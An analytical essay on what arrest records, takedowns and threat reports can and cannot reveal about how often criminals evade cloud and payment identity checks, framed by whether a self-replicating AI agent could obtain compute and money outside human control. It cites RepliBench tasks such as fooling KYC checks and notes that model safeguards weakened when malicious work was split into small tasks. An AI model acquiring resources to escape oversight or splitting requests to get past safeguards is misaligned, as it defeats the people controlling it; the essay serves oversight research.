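# What cybercrime records can and cannot show about how easily compute and payment controls are evaded

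## Why detected cases do not give the evasion rate

Compute and payment controls are the checks that cloud providers, banks and payment companies use to decide who may rent servers, hold an account or move money. Each of these companies is a chokepoint because an actor has to go through it to get a resource, and it can refuse. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes banks this way. Ordinary currency is mostly held in financial institutions, which can halt transactions and freeze accounts, and US rules require them to identify their customers (known as Know Your Customer, or KYC). *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) makes a similar case for companies that rent out computing power. It describes identity checks as feasible because these companies already collect names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses, though a well-resourced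 actor hiding its identity may call for more than routine checks.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser or a payment account. It would need servers, money and a way past identity checks to keep running outside human control. Criminals have sought the same three things under false pretences for decades, so people debating what such an agent could get look to criminals' track record.

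It is fairly uncontroversial that a self-replicating AI agent would need compute and a way to pay. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, which tests whether AI systems could copy themselves across the internet, includes the tasks of signing up for a cloud account and fooling a simple know-your-customer (KYC) check. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes using these needs to control such agents. An agent would have to present a credential to get compute, payment or data from a participating firm, and the firm would turn unregistered agents away. How much that would achieve depends on how often such checks stop the actors they are supposed to stop. Evidence about criminals' habits does not settle this. The 2025 paper on cryptocurrency observes that money launderers favour it because it escapes the banks' control, and infers that it will "presumably" appeal to AI agents too. That is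 a reasonable guess about which route an agent would try, but it does not show how often the attempt would work.

### One count, two unknowns

Take all the prohibited attempts at one chokepoint over a year. Each ends in one of three ways:

- the chokepoint blocks it (B);
- the actor gets through, and someone later finds and records the abuse (C);
- the actor gets through, and nobody ever does (U).

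The evasion rate, or porosity, is the share of attempts that get through the controls. The detection probability, d, is the chance that an actor who got through later appears in the record.

Porosity = (C + U) / (B + C + U)

d = C / (C + U)

The second line rearranges to C + U = C / d. Write A for the total number of attempts, B + C + U, and the first line becomes:

Porosity = C / (d × A)

A count of caught cases gives C but not d or A, and without those, porosity could be almost anything. In each of the three invented examples below, every offender makes one attempt and the record contains 100 offenders.

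| | Attempts (A) | Blocked (B) | Through and caught (C) | Through and never caught (U) | Detection probability (d) | Porosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| Case 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 8,900 | 1.1% | 90% |
| Case 3 | 100,000 | 99,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% | 1% |

An analyst who had only the 100 names could not tell these cases apart. People tend to misjudge case 3, where the chokepoint stops 99 attempts in 100 but the system sounds broken because nine offenders go free for every one in the file. Case 1 has no hidden offenders, but its chokepoint lets through ten times the share of attempts.

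If a provider also publishes its blocked attempts, readers can calculate a minimum for porosity. Porosity rises with U, so setting U to zero gives the minimum, C / (B + C). In case 1 this is 10%, which is the true porosity. In case 2 it is about 9%, but the true porosity is 90%. The provider cannot find the true figure from its own records, because the actors in U look like paying customers.

The formula can be rearranged as C = A × porosity × d, so a rise in recorded cases does not by itself show that the controls have weakened. If recorded cases double in a year, attempts may have doubled, the controls may have weakened, or the police may have made reporting easier by opening an online form.

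Forgetting the unknowns leads to two opposite mistakes. One is to conclude that the controls work because every known offender ended up banned or arrested. A record of caught offenders leaves out everyone who wasn't caught, so it would look just as reassuring in case 2. The other is to conclude that the controls leak because the list of cases is long, when it may be long because a very large number of people tried. For example, Lawfare reported in 2026 that Operation Endgame, a multinational police effort, had taken down 106 servers and domains belonging to SocGholish, a network that spread malware disguised as software updates. That count could be taken as proof that criminals get servers easily or that they lose them. Either conclusion would require knowing how many servers and domains the operators tried to get and how many they still have.

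### The dark figure

Criminologists faced this problem long before cybercrime. They call the offences missing from a given record its dark figure, and *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime* (Bellert, Günster and Kozbur, 2026) traces the idea to Adolphe Quetelet in 1832. According to *Sizing cybercrime* (2016), officials later argued over whether to count reported crimes, indictments, prosecutions or convictions, and by 1930 both the United States and the United Kingdom had settled on crimes reported to the police.

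Each of those choices leaves something out. *The Darkfield of Cybercrime* (Kleinewiese, 2022) describes police figures as the product of the crimes themselves, victims' decisions to report them, and the way police investigate, classify and record them. Victim surveys also miss cases, but different ones, so the dark figure (the cases a record misses) is specific to each record. If a cloud provider closes a fraudulent account and tells nobody, the case is in C for the provider's own log but is missing from police records. The detection probability therefore depends on which record is used, even though the provider's sign-up page is no easier or harder to evade.

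Cases also move from U to C over time. Bellert and colleagues cite an IBM figure of 207 days for the average time to detect a cyberattack, so any count made today will put some cases in U that will surface next year.

Bellert and colleagues studied police data on cybercrime against companies in two Swiss cantons, St. Gallen and Zug. Companies reported incidents at monthly rates of 0.03% and 0.01%, respectively. The preliminary estimates of the true monthly rates are 9.8% to 17.9% in St. Gallen and 2.4% to 10.8% in Zug, which would mean that more than 99% of cases never reached the police file. These estimates depend on finding variables that affect crime without affecting its detection, or the reverse, so any doubt about the variables applies to the estimates too. Even if the estimates are right, they roughly measure C + U for Swiss companies and do not include B. Quoting the 99% as evidence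 that controls fail therefore confuses 1 − d, the share of cases that go undetected, with porosity.

### Detection bias, survivorship bias and Wald's aircraft

Records can miss cases, and the cases they include can differ in kind from those they miss. The term detection bias covers both problems. Careless offenders are easier to catch, so records of caught offenders probably make offenders as a whole look more careless than they are. Technical arrangements can also skew the records. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022), which ranked hosting companies by the abuse found on their networks, points out that when a phishing site sits behind a reverse proxy (an intermediary server that relays the traffic), observers cannot see the address of the machine that hosts it. The intermediary then appears in the data instead of the host.

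Survivorship bias arises when researchers study only the cases that lasted long enough, or took the right form, to be seen. Researchers will rarely study a criminal hosting service that collapses in its first week, so the services they do study will look sturdier than the average one. Bellert and colleagues note a similar problem in research on price-fixing cartels, where the lifetimes of detected cartels may not represent those of cartels in general.

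The standard illustration is the work of Abraham Wald, a mathematician in a wartime research group at Columbia University. In the popular story, generals want to armour bombers where the returning planes have the most holes, and Wald tells them to armour the engines, because planes hit there did not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's surviving memoranda give no advice about armour, although his colleague W. Allen Wallis later recalled that the military leaned towards protecting the parts with the most hits.

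What Wald did write down is more useful here than the legend, because it shows what a correction requires. One invented example in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), a reprint of the memoranda, has 400 planes going out and 359 returning. Of those that return, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Let q be the chance that a plane survives a single hit, and assume that earlier hits do not weaken it and that only hits bring planes down. The planes that came back with one hit are then a fraction q of all those that took exactly one, the planes with two hits are a fraction q² of theirs, and so on. Dividing by these fractions puts the lost planes back in, and the total must equal the share of planes that took any hit at all, which is 160 out of 400:

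0.170/q + 0.072/q² + 0.030/q³ + 0.025/q⁴ = 0.4

The solution is q = 0.85. Wald then estimated the danger of a hit to each part of the plane. The engines make up 26.9% of the surface but took only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. If enemy fire lands evenly over the surface, the other engine hits were on planes that did not return, and the chance of surviving an engine hit is (0.193 / 0.269) × 0.85, or 0.61. A single engine hit therefore downs a plane with probability 0.39. For a hit to the fuselage, where returning planes have the most holes, the probability is 0.05.

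Wald could do this because the example gives the number of planes sent out, and the method doesn't work without it. If only 359 planes had flown, the same holes in the same planes would give q = 1, meaning that hits are harmless. If 800 had flown, q would be about 0.48. Wald also used the surface area of each part as a baseline, which showed that engine hits were scarce. Cybercrime records usually lack both the number of attempts and a baseline for what the full range of attempts looks like.

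Another difference is that Wald saw the planes that made it home, whereas police files mostly show offenders who were caught. Readers of police files are therefore likely to overestimate how often offenders fail, while readers of studies of long-running criminal services are likely to underestimate it.

### Attempts that nobody makes

Even a perfect count of B, C and U would omit the people the control deterred. Someone who sees a request for a passport photo and closes the page may never be counted in A, although stopping that person is part of the control's purpose.

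Deterrence can make a better control look worse. Suppose 1,000 people try to get through a chokepoint and 100 succeed, a porosity of 10%. The provider then tightens its checks, and 800 of the less capable people stop trying. Of the remaining 200, 80 succeed. Porosity has risen to 40%, although the number of people who get through has fallen by a fifth.

Attempts may also disappear from one chokepoint because they have moved to another. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) describes an example involving booters, which are services that knock websites offline for a fee. Many of them took payment through PayPal. Working with PayPal, the researchers monitored the payment methods and merchant accounts of 60 booters for about six weeks in the spring of 2014 as part of an effort to cut off their payments. The effort greatly disrupted most of the booters, but it required constant monitoring and pushed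 the services towards Bitcoin. PayPal's own records would show the attempts dwindling, which was a real success for PayPal, but they could not show how much of the business had ended and how much was now taking payment elsewhere.

### Porosity, survival time and scale

An intruder who gets through a chokepoint also needs the access to last. Survival time is how long it lasts before someone cuts it off, and it can be short even where porosity is high. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* measured something close to survival time when it recorded the mean and median time that phishing pages stayed up on each of the 20 most abused networks. Those figures help show how fast a host reacts, but they don't measure how many would-be phishers the host refused. Under the proposal in *Law at the Speed of AI*, a credential check would lower porosity, and a power to revoke credentials, which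 would stop the device itself, would shorten survival time.

Porosity and survival time together determine how many accounts an actor can hold at once. If attempts arrive at a steady rate, the average number of live accounts equals attempts per day × porosity × average survival in days (Little's law). An actor who makes 100 attempts a day at a provider with 10% porosity, and loses each account after two days, holds about 20 accounts. At a provider that lets through only 1% of attempts but takes 60 days to notice each account, the same actor holds about 60.

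Porosity is also a rate per attempt, and a persistent actor will try more than once. At 1% porosity, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Assuming independence overstates the actor's chances, because real providers try to link repeat attempts, but low porosity still does not mean that a determined actor stays out.

The scale an operation can reach depends on whichever resource is hardest to expand. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) recounts how Levchenko and colleagues traced the email spam business from end to end and found that the vast majority of purchases cleared through a handful of acquiring banks, the banks that process card payments for merchants. Spammers could replace a domain or a server far more easily than a bank. The paper describes the same pattern in later studies: accounts, traffic and servers are cheap and quick to multiply, while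 ways to turn abuse into money are scarce, face identity and regulatory review, and grow slowly. A spammer could therefore evade the controls at nearly every hosting company and still be limited to the sales that a few banks would process.

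## Arrests, prosecutions and takedowns

Police and court files contain some of the most carefully checked evidence of how criminals get servers, accounts and money, but they cover few offences. Someone has to notice the offence and report it. The police then have to investigate and identify a suspect within their legal reach, prosecutors have to bring charges, and the authorities have to announce the case.

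### From offence to public record

The table follows 10,000 hypothetical offences by people who got past a chokepoint. Each percentage is the share of the remaining cases that pass that step.

| Step | What drops out | Share passing | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | Abuse that looks like ordinary custom | 50% | 5,000 |
| Someone tells the police | Cases that a bank or provider settles itself | 40% | 2,000 |
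| The police investigate | Small losses, and cases that need specialists the force lacks | 30% | 600 |
| Investigators identify a suspect | Careful offenders | 40% | 240 |
| The suspect is within legal reach | Suspects in countries that will not hand them over | 50% | 120 |
| Prosecutors bring charges | Cases with weak evidence | 60% | 72 |
| The authorities announce the case | Sealed and routine cases | 80% | 58 |

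No single step is very strict, but only 0.6% of the offences become public, which is the detection probability for this record. If the police investigated 60% of reported cases instead of 30%, that probability would double without any change at the chokepoint.

The steps also affect which offenders appear. Suppose investigators identify 80% of amateurs and can reach 90% of those, but identify only 20% of professionals and can reach 10% of those. If both groups commit the same number of offences and the other steps remove the same share of each group, the record will contain 36 amateurs for every professional. A reader might conclude that professionals rarely get past the controls, or rarely try.

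Charges do not always follow an arrest. US prosecutors have charged Chinese and Russian officers whom they could not arrest, and such people appear in counts of charges but not of arrests.

US cybercrime counts depend heavily on how police record and report cases. Until 2021 the main US crime statistics had no way to code cybercrime among their core offences, according to the National Academies. A newer reporting system did have a category for hacking, which included malware infections. But Security Boulevard's *FBI's Crime Data Explorer* (2018) found that only 189 of the country's 18,855 police agencies submitted a hacking case in 2016. Slow adoption explains much of that gap, since only 6,191 agencies used the new system, but just 3% of those agencies submitted a hacking case.

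The number of fraud arrests in an area also depends partly on whether the FBI has a specialist squad there. *FBI Fraud Arrests by Field Office 2018* (Warner, 2019) lists 3.4 fraud arrests per 100,000 people in Miami and 0.2 in Charlotte. In Los Angeles, fraud made up 27.6% of the FBI's arrests, against 10.9% nationally. Warner attributes this to the Los Angeles office being big enough to have a squad for business email compromise (fraud through hacked or faked business email), which arrests people whose victims live all over the world.

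### The claim that under 1% of incidents lead to enforcement

The best-known estimate, from the American think tank Third Way, is that less than 1% of malicious cyber incidents lead to an arrest. *To Catch a Hacker* (Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, 2018) reached this figure by dividing the number of arrests in 2016 by the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received that year.

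They could not find a published total for arrests, so they added three figures:

- 581 from state and local police, under "hacking/computer invasion";
- 251 from the Secret Service;
- 49 to 105 from the FBI, an assumption taken from its hacking arrests in 2015 and 2014.

These add up to between 881 and 937, although the paper gives 871 to 927. The resulting rate is about 0.31%. Since only about one victim in six goes to the police, Eoyang and colleagues suggested the effective rate may be closer to 0.05%.

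The largest of the three figures, 581, seems to be a mistake, because the FBI announcement reproduced in American Security Today's *FBI Releases 2016 NIBRS Crime Reporting Data* gives it as the number of hacking offences, not arrests. Without those offences, the total is 300 to 356 arrests plus an unknown number by state and local police. By counting them, the paper probably made enforcement look better than it was.

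Other problems push the estimate the opposite way. The complaints cover many kinds of online fraud, whereas the arrests are mostly for hacking. By the paper's count, at most 193,700 of the complaints could credibly be attempted breaches. Warner's table lists 2,645 FBI fraud arrests in 2018, and an arrest count for that year that covered the same crimes as the complaints would include any of these that concerned online fraud. The state and local figure also came from only about 37% of the agencies in the national reporting programme.

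The units don't match either, because arrests are counted by person and complaints by incident. If each of the 927 people arrested had been responsible for 50 complaints, 15.5% of complaints would have an arrested offender, not 0.31%. The timing differs too, since many of the people arrested in 2016 will have offended in earlier years.

Eoyang and colleagues call the calculation "challenging if not impossible", and Third Way's *The Need for Better Metrics on Cybercrime* repeats that the data are incomplete. But Third Way's *2020 Reader's Guide to Understanding the US Cyber Enforcement Architecture and Budget* turns the estimate into a much stronger claim, that less than 1% of malicious cyber *actors* are ever arrested. A low arrest rate per offence does not imply this, because someone who runs an independent 0.31% risk of arrest at each of 100 offences has a 27% chance of being arrested at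 some point.

At best, the enforcement rate estimates how likely offenders are to be detected and arrested. Even a perfect rate would not show how often people evade controls, because victims' complaints leave out everyone a cloud provider or bank turned away.

A control can also cut off an offender without an arrest. If a provider closes a fraudulent account within an hour and nobody is arrested, the case still counts as impunity in Third Way's ratio. Police cannot arrest an AI agent, so porosity and survival time are the useful measures for comparing offenders with agents.

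### Matching arrested people to criminal forums

Researchers also use arrests to judge which parts of the criminal economy matter. In *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep*, Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) studied which underground forums support real trade and which are mostly beginners cheating each other. They called a forum "successful" if they could find at least one cybercriminal who was arrested for something they had sold there.

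The paper's list of arrests came from arresttracker.com, a volunteer-run website that had collected 2,775 cases from US Justice Department documents, Europol press releases and the media. The paper kept only the cases from 2011 to 2021 that included an online alias, which left 836 aliases belonging to 480 people. It describes these people variously as arrested, indicted and convicted, although those are different stages of a case.

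The researchers then searched for the aliases on 23 forums and found accounts with exactly the same name for 380 of them. A match counted as a "clear hit" only if the account was trading in what the person was accused of and the dates fitted. Twenty-five aliases, or 3% of the list, met this test, with 32 clear hits across nine forums. The strict test guards against copycats, but it also excludes people who changed their names slightly.

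Campobasso and colleagues acknowledge that the list is not guaranteed to be complete or correct, and that it covers only criminals whom US authorities had observed, sometimes through joint investigations. Five forums had apparently deleted posts from accounts the researchers searched for, and three had hidden some profiles. On one forum, five of the nine hidden profiles belonged to people linked to Infraud, a large card-fraud organisation. An arrest that puts an offender in police records can therefore also lead a forum to erase traces of them, so later studies of forums may miss some of the most important criminal services.

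The definition of success is also flawed, as the paper acknowledges, because a forum whose sellers never get caught would count as "unsuccessful". Ranking cloud providers by how often they appear in indictments would have the same flaw, since a provider that never noticed its criminal customers could look clean.

### Why takedown targets are unusual

A takedown is the seizure or shutdown of criminal infrastructure by police, a court or a provider. In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) studied the Dridex, Dorkbot and Dyre-Upatre operations, which spread malware. They chose these three because few other takedown targets were known from October 2015 to September 2016. For that period, they used download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week.

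The three operations responded differently to the takedowns, but it is hard to say how far the findings apply to others. Ife and colleagues name survivorship bias as a limitation, because the features that made these operations likely targets may set them apart from the rest. They also had few details about the police action, so they could not isolate its effects on the servers the police attacked.

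The operations that police take down are likely to be unusual. Police have more reason to act against an operation with many victims, and they need to find servers in places where a court or provider will cooperate. The operation also has to last long enough for them to complete an investigation. Suppose 90 out of 100 criminal operations collapse after two months and the other ten last three years. If an investigation takes a year, every takedown will be of one of those ten. The average operation lasts 5.4 months, but an analyst who studied only takedowns would think that operations usually last for years.

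Targets can also be unrepresentative in the other direction, because an operation that hides well enough may never become a target. A single source can miss even an important operation. Russian police arrested the operators of Dyre, a major banking trojan, yet its downloads were almost absent from the Symantec data, so the researchers had to study Upatre, the program that installed it, instead. They suggest that antivirus software may have failed to keep up with Dyre's constant changes, or that the sensors were at fault.

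Some takedowns produce no criminal case. *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 police dismantled more than 100 servers used by StealC, a password-stealing program. Police had already taken down its servers in June, but the operators had rebuilt. No one was arrested or charged, so a list of arrests would omit both the operators and the fact that they replaced their servers.

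### The Dutch seizure of May 2026

In May 2026 FIOD, the Dutch financial crime agency, arrested two men and seized more than 800 servers. FIOD did not name the company at the centre of the case, but journalists identified it as Stark Industries, a hosting company. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, and The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026) supply most of the timeline:

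- **10 February 2022:** the company is founded, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.
- **May 2024:** KrebsOnSecurity publishes an investigation linking Stark to cyberattacks on European targets.
- **20 May 2025:** the EU sanctions Stark and its owners.
- **September 2025:** KrebsOnSecurity reports that two Dutch-based companies, WorkTitans and MIRhosting, have taken over Stark's infrastructure.
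- **18 May 2026:** FIOD makes the arrests and seizes the servers.
- **22 May 2026:** FIOD announces the case.

NL Times' *Two arrested for facilitating pro-Russia cyberattacks, violating EU sanctions* (2026), published on Friday 22 May, dates the arrests to Monday 18 May.

Enforcement therefore came two years after the KrebsOnSecurity investigation and more than four years after the company's founding. Not all of that time was police delay, because the two men are suspected of breaking sanctions and Stark was not sanctioned until 20 May 2025. Enforcement came 363 days after that date.

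Sources also disagree about when the infrastructure changed hands. According to FIOD, as summarised by the law firm Willkie (2026), much of it moved to a new Dutch company shortly after the sanctions. KrebsOnSecurity dates the move to the two weeks before the sanctions, when news of them had already leaked. MIRhosting's founder, one of the arrested men, agrees that the move came before the sanctions but denies that it was meant to evade them. He also denies knowingly helping cybercriminals. In June 2026 the investigation was still open and neither he nor MIRhosting had been convicted, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* (2026).

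A search for arrests in early 2026 would have found nothing on this case. It may also be missing from later counts of hacking arrests, because the suspected offence is a breach of sanctions. Other investigations take as long or longer. *Police Seize 100+ Servers After Four-Year Investment Fraud Probe* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that police seized more than 100 servers after investigating a €4 million fraud for four years.

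### What a criminal case can prove

Despite these gaps, criminal cases can establish things that a survey or a security firm's estimate cannot. Investigators can seize servers and compel companies to hand over documents, and the defence can challenge the evidence at trial. *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that Dutch police obtained information on more than 3,000 customers when they raided another hosting company in October 2026. Claims in an indictment have been checked less than those behind a conviction, because an indictment is an accusation rather than a court's finding.

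Cases can also show that a particular route worked, and for how long. One clear match in the forum study was "Grandhost", an alias that a US indictment of October 2017 linked to bulletproof hosting, in which a company rents out servers and knowingly tolerates abuse. Campobasso and colleagues found Grandhost advertising this service on two forums in February 2010 and on a third that July. The last customer feedback they found was from July 2017, which suggests that Grandhost traded for more than seven years. The advertisements were still online for researchers to compare with the indictment.

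A newer case is Virtualine, the bulletproof host to which German investigators traced StealC's rebuilt network. According to court records cited in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026), it openly offered hosting for "all illegal/black hat activities". In June 2025, it boasted on a forum about ignoring complaints, and the FBI seized its domain in October 2026, so it operated for at least 16 months.

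One well-documented case is enough to show that someone can rent a server for crime, and that such a service can last at least as long as it did in that case. But bulletproof hosts don't try to keep criminals out, so Grandhost and Virtualine show only that criminals could avoid the stricter providers, not that anyone got past those providers' checks. The evidence also dates quickly. The Grandhost advertisements show what a criminal could rent between 2010 and 2017, and the companies that supplied the underlying servers may have changed their rules since.

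## Threat reports from security firms and AI developers

Companies that protect computer networks or run AI models publish threat reports, which describe the abuse they find. These reports often appear long before any court case would, and they cover many offenders who will never be arrested. But each company sees only part of the abuse and chooses which part of that to investigate and publish.

### How a case becomes a report

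A company can report only what it can see. Security firms mostly see their customers' machines and the break-ins that clients hire them to investigate. For the May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google drew on its Gemini AI models, its own research and the work of Mandiant, its incident response unit.

AI developers see what people do with their models but often not what happens next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it may spot a propaganda campaign while someone is still building it, but can no longer see the campaign once it goes live. Some services that provide access to models also keep no record of conversations. One platform used such a service to hide the work of virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

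The company's software then has to flag something, and crude abuse is easier to flag. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less well when the user broke the work into small tasks. Other leads come from outside tips, which depend on somebody else having already noticed the abuse. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a group that investigates the Wagner mercenaries, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI.

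Analysts then decide which flags to investigate. In May 2026 Anthropic's software blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to alter the chikungunya virus. The company had evidence that its software had blocked every related exchange, but it investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It might not have investigated a blocked request on a less alarming subject.

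The last step is deciding what to publish. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) describes three products that security firms offer: free public reports, fuller reports for subscribers, and protection services. The free reports advertise the other two. Maschmeyer and colleagues therefore expected firms to favour cases with an unusual technique, a prominent victim or a notorious attacker. One researcher at a security firm told them that a case needs to be "something unique, something that hasn't been reported before". *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), Google's announcement of the November edition of its threat report, also promotes the company's own AI security product alongside the findings.

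A criminal who rents an ordinary server with a stolen card would probably meet none of the three criteria. Routine methods of evading compute and payment controls may therefore be common but rarely appear in public reports.

### Threats missing from commercial reports

To test for this selection, Maschmeyer and colleagues collected 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 by security firms and 71 by independent research centres. They coded each report for its victims, its suspected attackers and how much it covered civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities, who can rarely afford expensive protection.

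Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society. Of these, 22 made it their main focus, 30 made it a secondary focus, and 30 mentioned it in passing. Eight commercial reports tracked the use of commercial spyware, although Citizen Lab, a university research group, had detected infrastructure for such spyware in 51 countries by 2018.

The 13% figure proves little by itself, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. Comparing the reports on one group of attackers with that group's known targets is more convincing. APT28, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, appeared in 57 commercial reports, of which only 15 mentioned civil society. Yet the security firm SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets in one APT28 email campaign were activists, journalists and other members of civil society. Citizen Lab put the share at 21% in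 another campaign. If these campaigns were typical, most reports on APT28 left out one of its main groups of targets.

The suspected attackers also differed between the commercial and independent reports. When commercial reports attributed an attack on civil society to a government, 88% of the attributions were to China, Russia or Iran. The independent reports attributed six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to governments that were absent from the commercial reports, including Mexico, Ethiopia and several Gulf states.

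The independent reports are not a neutral benchmark. Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that these centres choose to study civil society, and one of them, Deibert, founded Citizen Lab. The comparison still shows that whole categories of attacks can be nearly absent from commercial reports. Counts of attacks by country or type of victim based on those reports would therefore partly reflect which customers the firms wanted.

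### Two paid feeds with little in common

Security firms also sell data feeds of "indicators", such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints that a group of attackers uses. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared the feeds of two leading vendors and found almost no overlap, either between the two or with four large free feeds. Subscribers might expect two good feeds on the same group to be similar.

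Because the vendors might have been following different attackers, the researchers also compared indicators for 22 groups that both claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of one vendor's indicators for a group also appeared in the other's feed. When both vendors listed an indicator, the second did so about a month after the first, on average.

The two vendors' feeds overlapped so little that a subscriber to one would miss most of what the other vendor knew about the same attackers. The overlap alone does not show how much both vendors missed. Capture-recapture methods try to estimate that from the overlap, but low overlap can also arise because the vendors see different regions or record different kinds of indicator.

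Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat intelligence feeds and found they cared more about saving their analysts' time than about complete coverage. Vendors therefore have little commercial reason to make their feeds complete, and a count from one feed is a poor guide to how many servers or accounts a criminal group holds.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

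AI developers have an advantage over security firms because they run the service being abused and can examine the accounts directly. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the largest published study of this kind, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. For each one, the team summarised the activity and matched its techniques to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Most accounts (69%) had used Claude to develop attack tools, mainly malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for "lateral movement", or spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network.

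The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Because the parts are added, not multiplied, an account can score highly without any known victim. Guru and colleagues say the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

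The team chose the 832 accounts from those Anthropic had banned because it had enough detail about their activity to map their techniques. This is not a random sample. An account that Anthropic closed after its first suspicious request would probably have left too little to map, so the sample is likely to favour accounts that lasted longer and did more, which is a form of survivorship bias. The study also treats each account as one actor, so it could count a person twice if they came back under a new name.

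All 832 had passed Anthropic's sign-up checks or were using an account that had. The study therefore covers only C, the cases that got through and were caught, and we cannot calculate porosity from it.

### How better detection can look like rising risk

In the study, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half-year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they say better detection may have contributed to the rise.

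Better detection alone could produce the whole rise. In the invented example below, the number and mix of malicious accounts stay the same, but the company gets better at finding and documenting the riskier ones.

| | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk accounts in existence | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share found and documented | 10% | 25% |
| Higher-risk accounts in the study | 100 | 250 |
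| Low-risk accounts in existence | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share found and documented | 20% | 20% |
| Low-risk accounts in the study | 200 | 200 |
| **Higher-risk share of the study** | **33%** | **56%** |

The number of accounts in the study also rises from 300 to 450, which a reader could easily mistake for growth in the number of attackers.

The example uses a true mix of half and half, but the result does not depend on that. If r is the detection probability for higher-risk accounts divided by that for low-risk accounts, then:

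higher-risk ÷ low-risk accounts in the study = r × (higher-risk ÷ low-risk accounts in existence)

The study's ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.50 (33.5/66.5) to 1.28 (56.1/43.9). If the true mix stayed constant, the detection rate for higher-risk accounts relative to low-risk ones must have grown about 2.5 times. A smaller increase would explain only part of the rise. If detection had improved more for low-risk accounts, the true rise would be larger than the published one.

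Anthropic had reason to look harder for dangerous users in the second half-year. In November 2025 it reported a cyber-espionage campaign in which the attackers used Claude Code, its programming tool, to carry out large parts of the operation. That case received the maximum score of 100. The study does not show how much detection changed as a result.

Changes in scoring could also have contributed to the rise, because the risk score is based partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers, the programs that flag suspicious use. If those classifiers became more sensitive, the same behaviour could receive a higher score. For this to explain the full rise, about a third of the accounts that would once have rated as low risk would have to move up a category.

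Guru and colleagues offer some evidence of a real change. Attackers' use of Claude to list the accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% between the two periods, and automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12%. However, these figures come from the same 832 accounts. A company that caught more of the attackers working inside victims' networks would record more account listing and data theft even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

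Some real increase is plausible because AI models improved a great deal during that year. To measure it, Anthropic could run the same detection tools on the activity logs from both periods, or have investigators review a random sample of accounts from each.

### Reports on notable cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from hacking and fraud to weapons development. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel it has found. They show what some actors managed to do, but not how common any method is.

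One Russian-speaking group automated sign-ups, including the identity checks, at cryptocurrency exchanges and online marketplaces, and stockpiled the verified accounts. The case shows that the checks can fail, but not how often they do.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) focuses on a system called exploit_agent. According to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), the system compared the code of popular web applications before and after security updates, identified the flaw each update had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole process with no human involved.

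Google learned of the system from a server its operators had left exposed to the internet. The server held attack scripts, stolen data and a configuration file with comments in Russian. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google based its attribution on such comments and did not name a group or a state. More careful operators could have run the same system earlier without Google finding it, so "first" in the title means only the first that Google saw.

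Detection bias may also affect reports of AI-run attacks more widely. Markovic reports Google's view that current attack tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. If so, reports will overrepresent attacks that leave such traces for now. Google expects the tools to become stealthier, in which case recorded attacks could fall while actual attacks rise.

Public warnings also lag behind the attacks. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, one of these attack tools, on 13 November 2026 and said attackers had been using it since at least August.

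### How long access lasted

Survival time would be one of the most useful things for an AI developer to publish, since it knows when an account opened and when it closed. Anthropic's September report has no general figure for the time from first misuse to ban, but several cases include a duration:

| Case | Duration | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | About three weeks | Use of one stolen API key to attack other organisations |
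| French-speaking hacktivist | One month | A campaign run entirely on stolen API keys |
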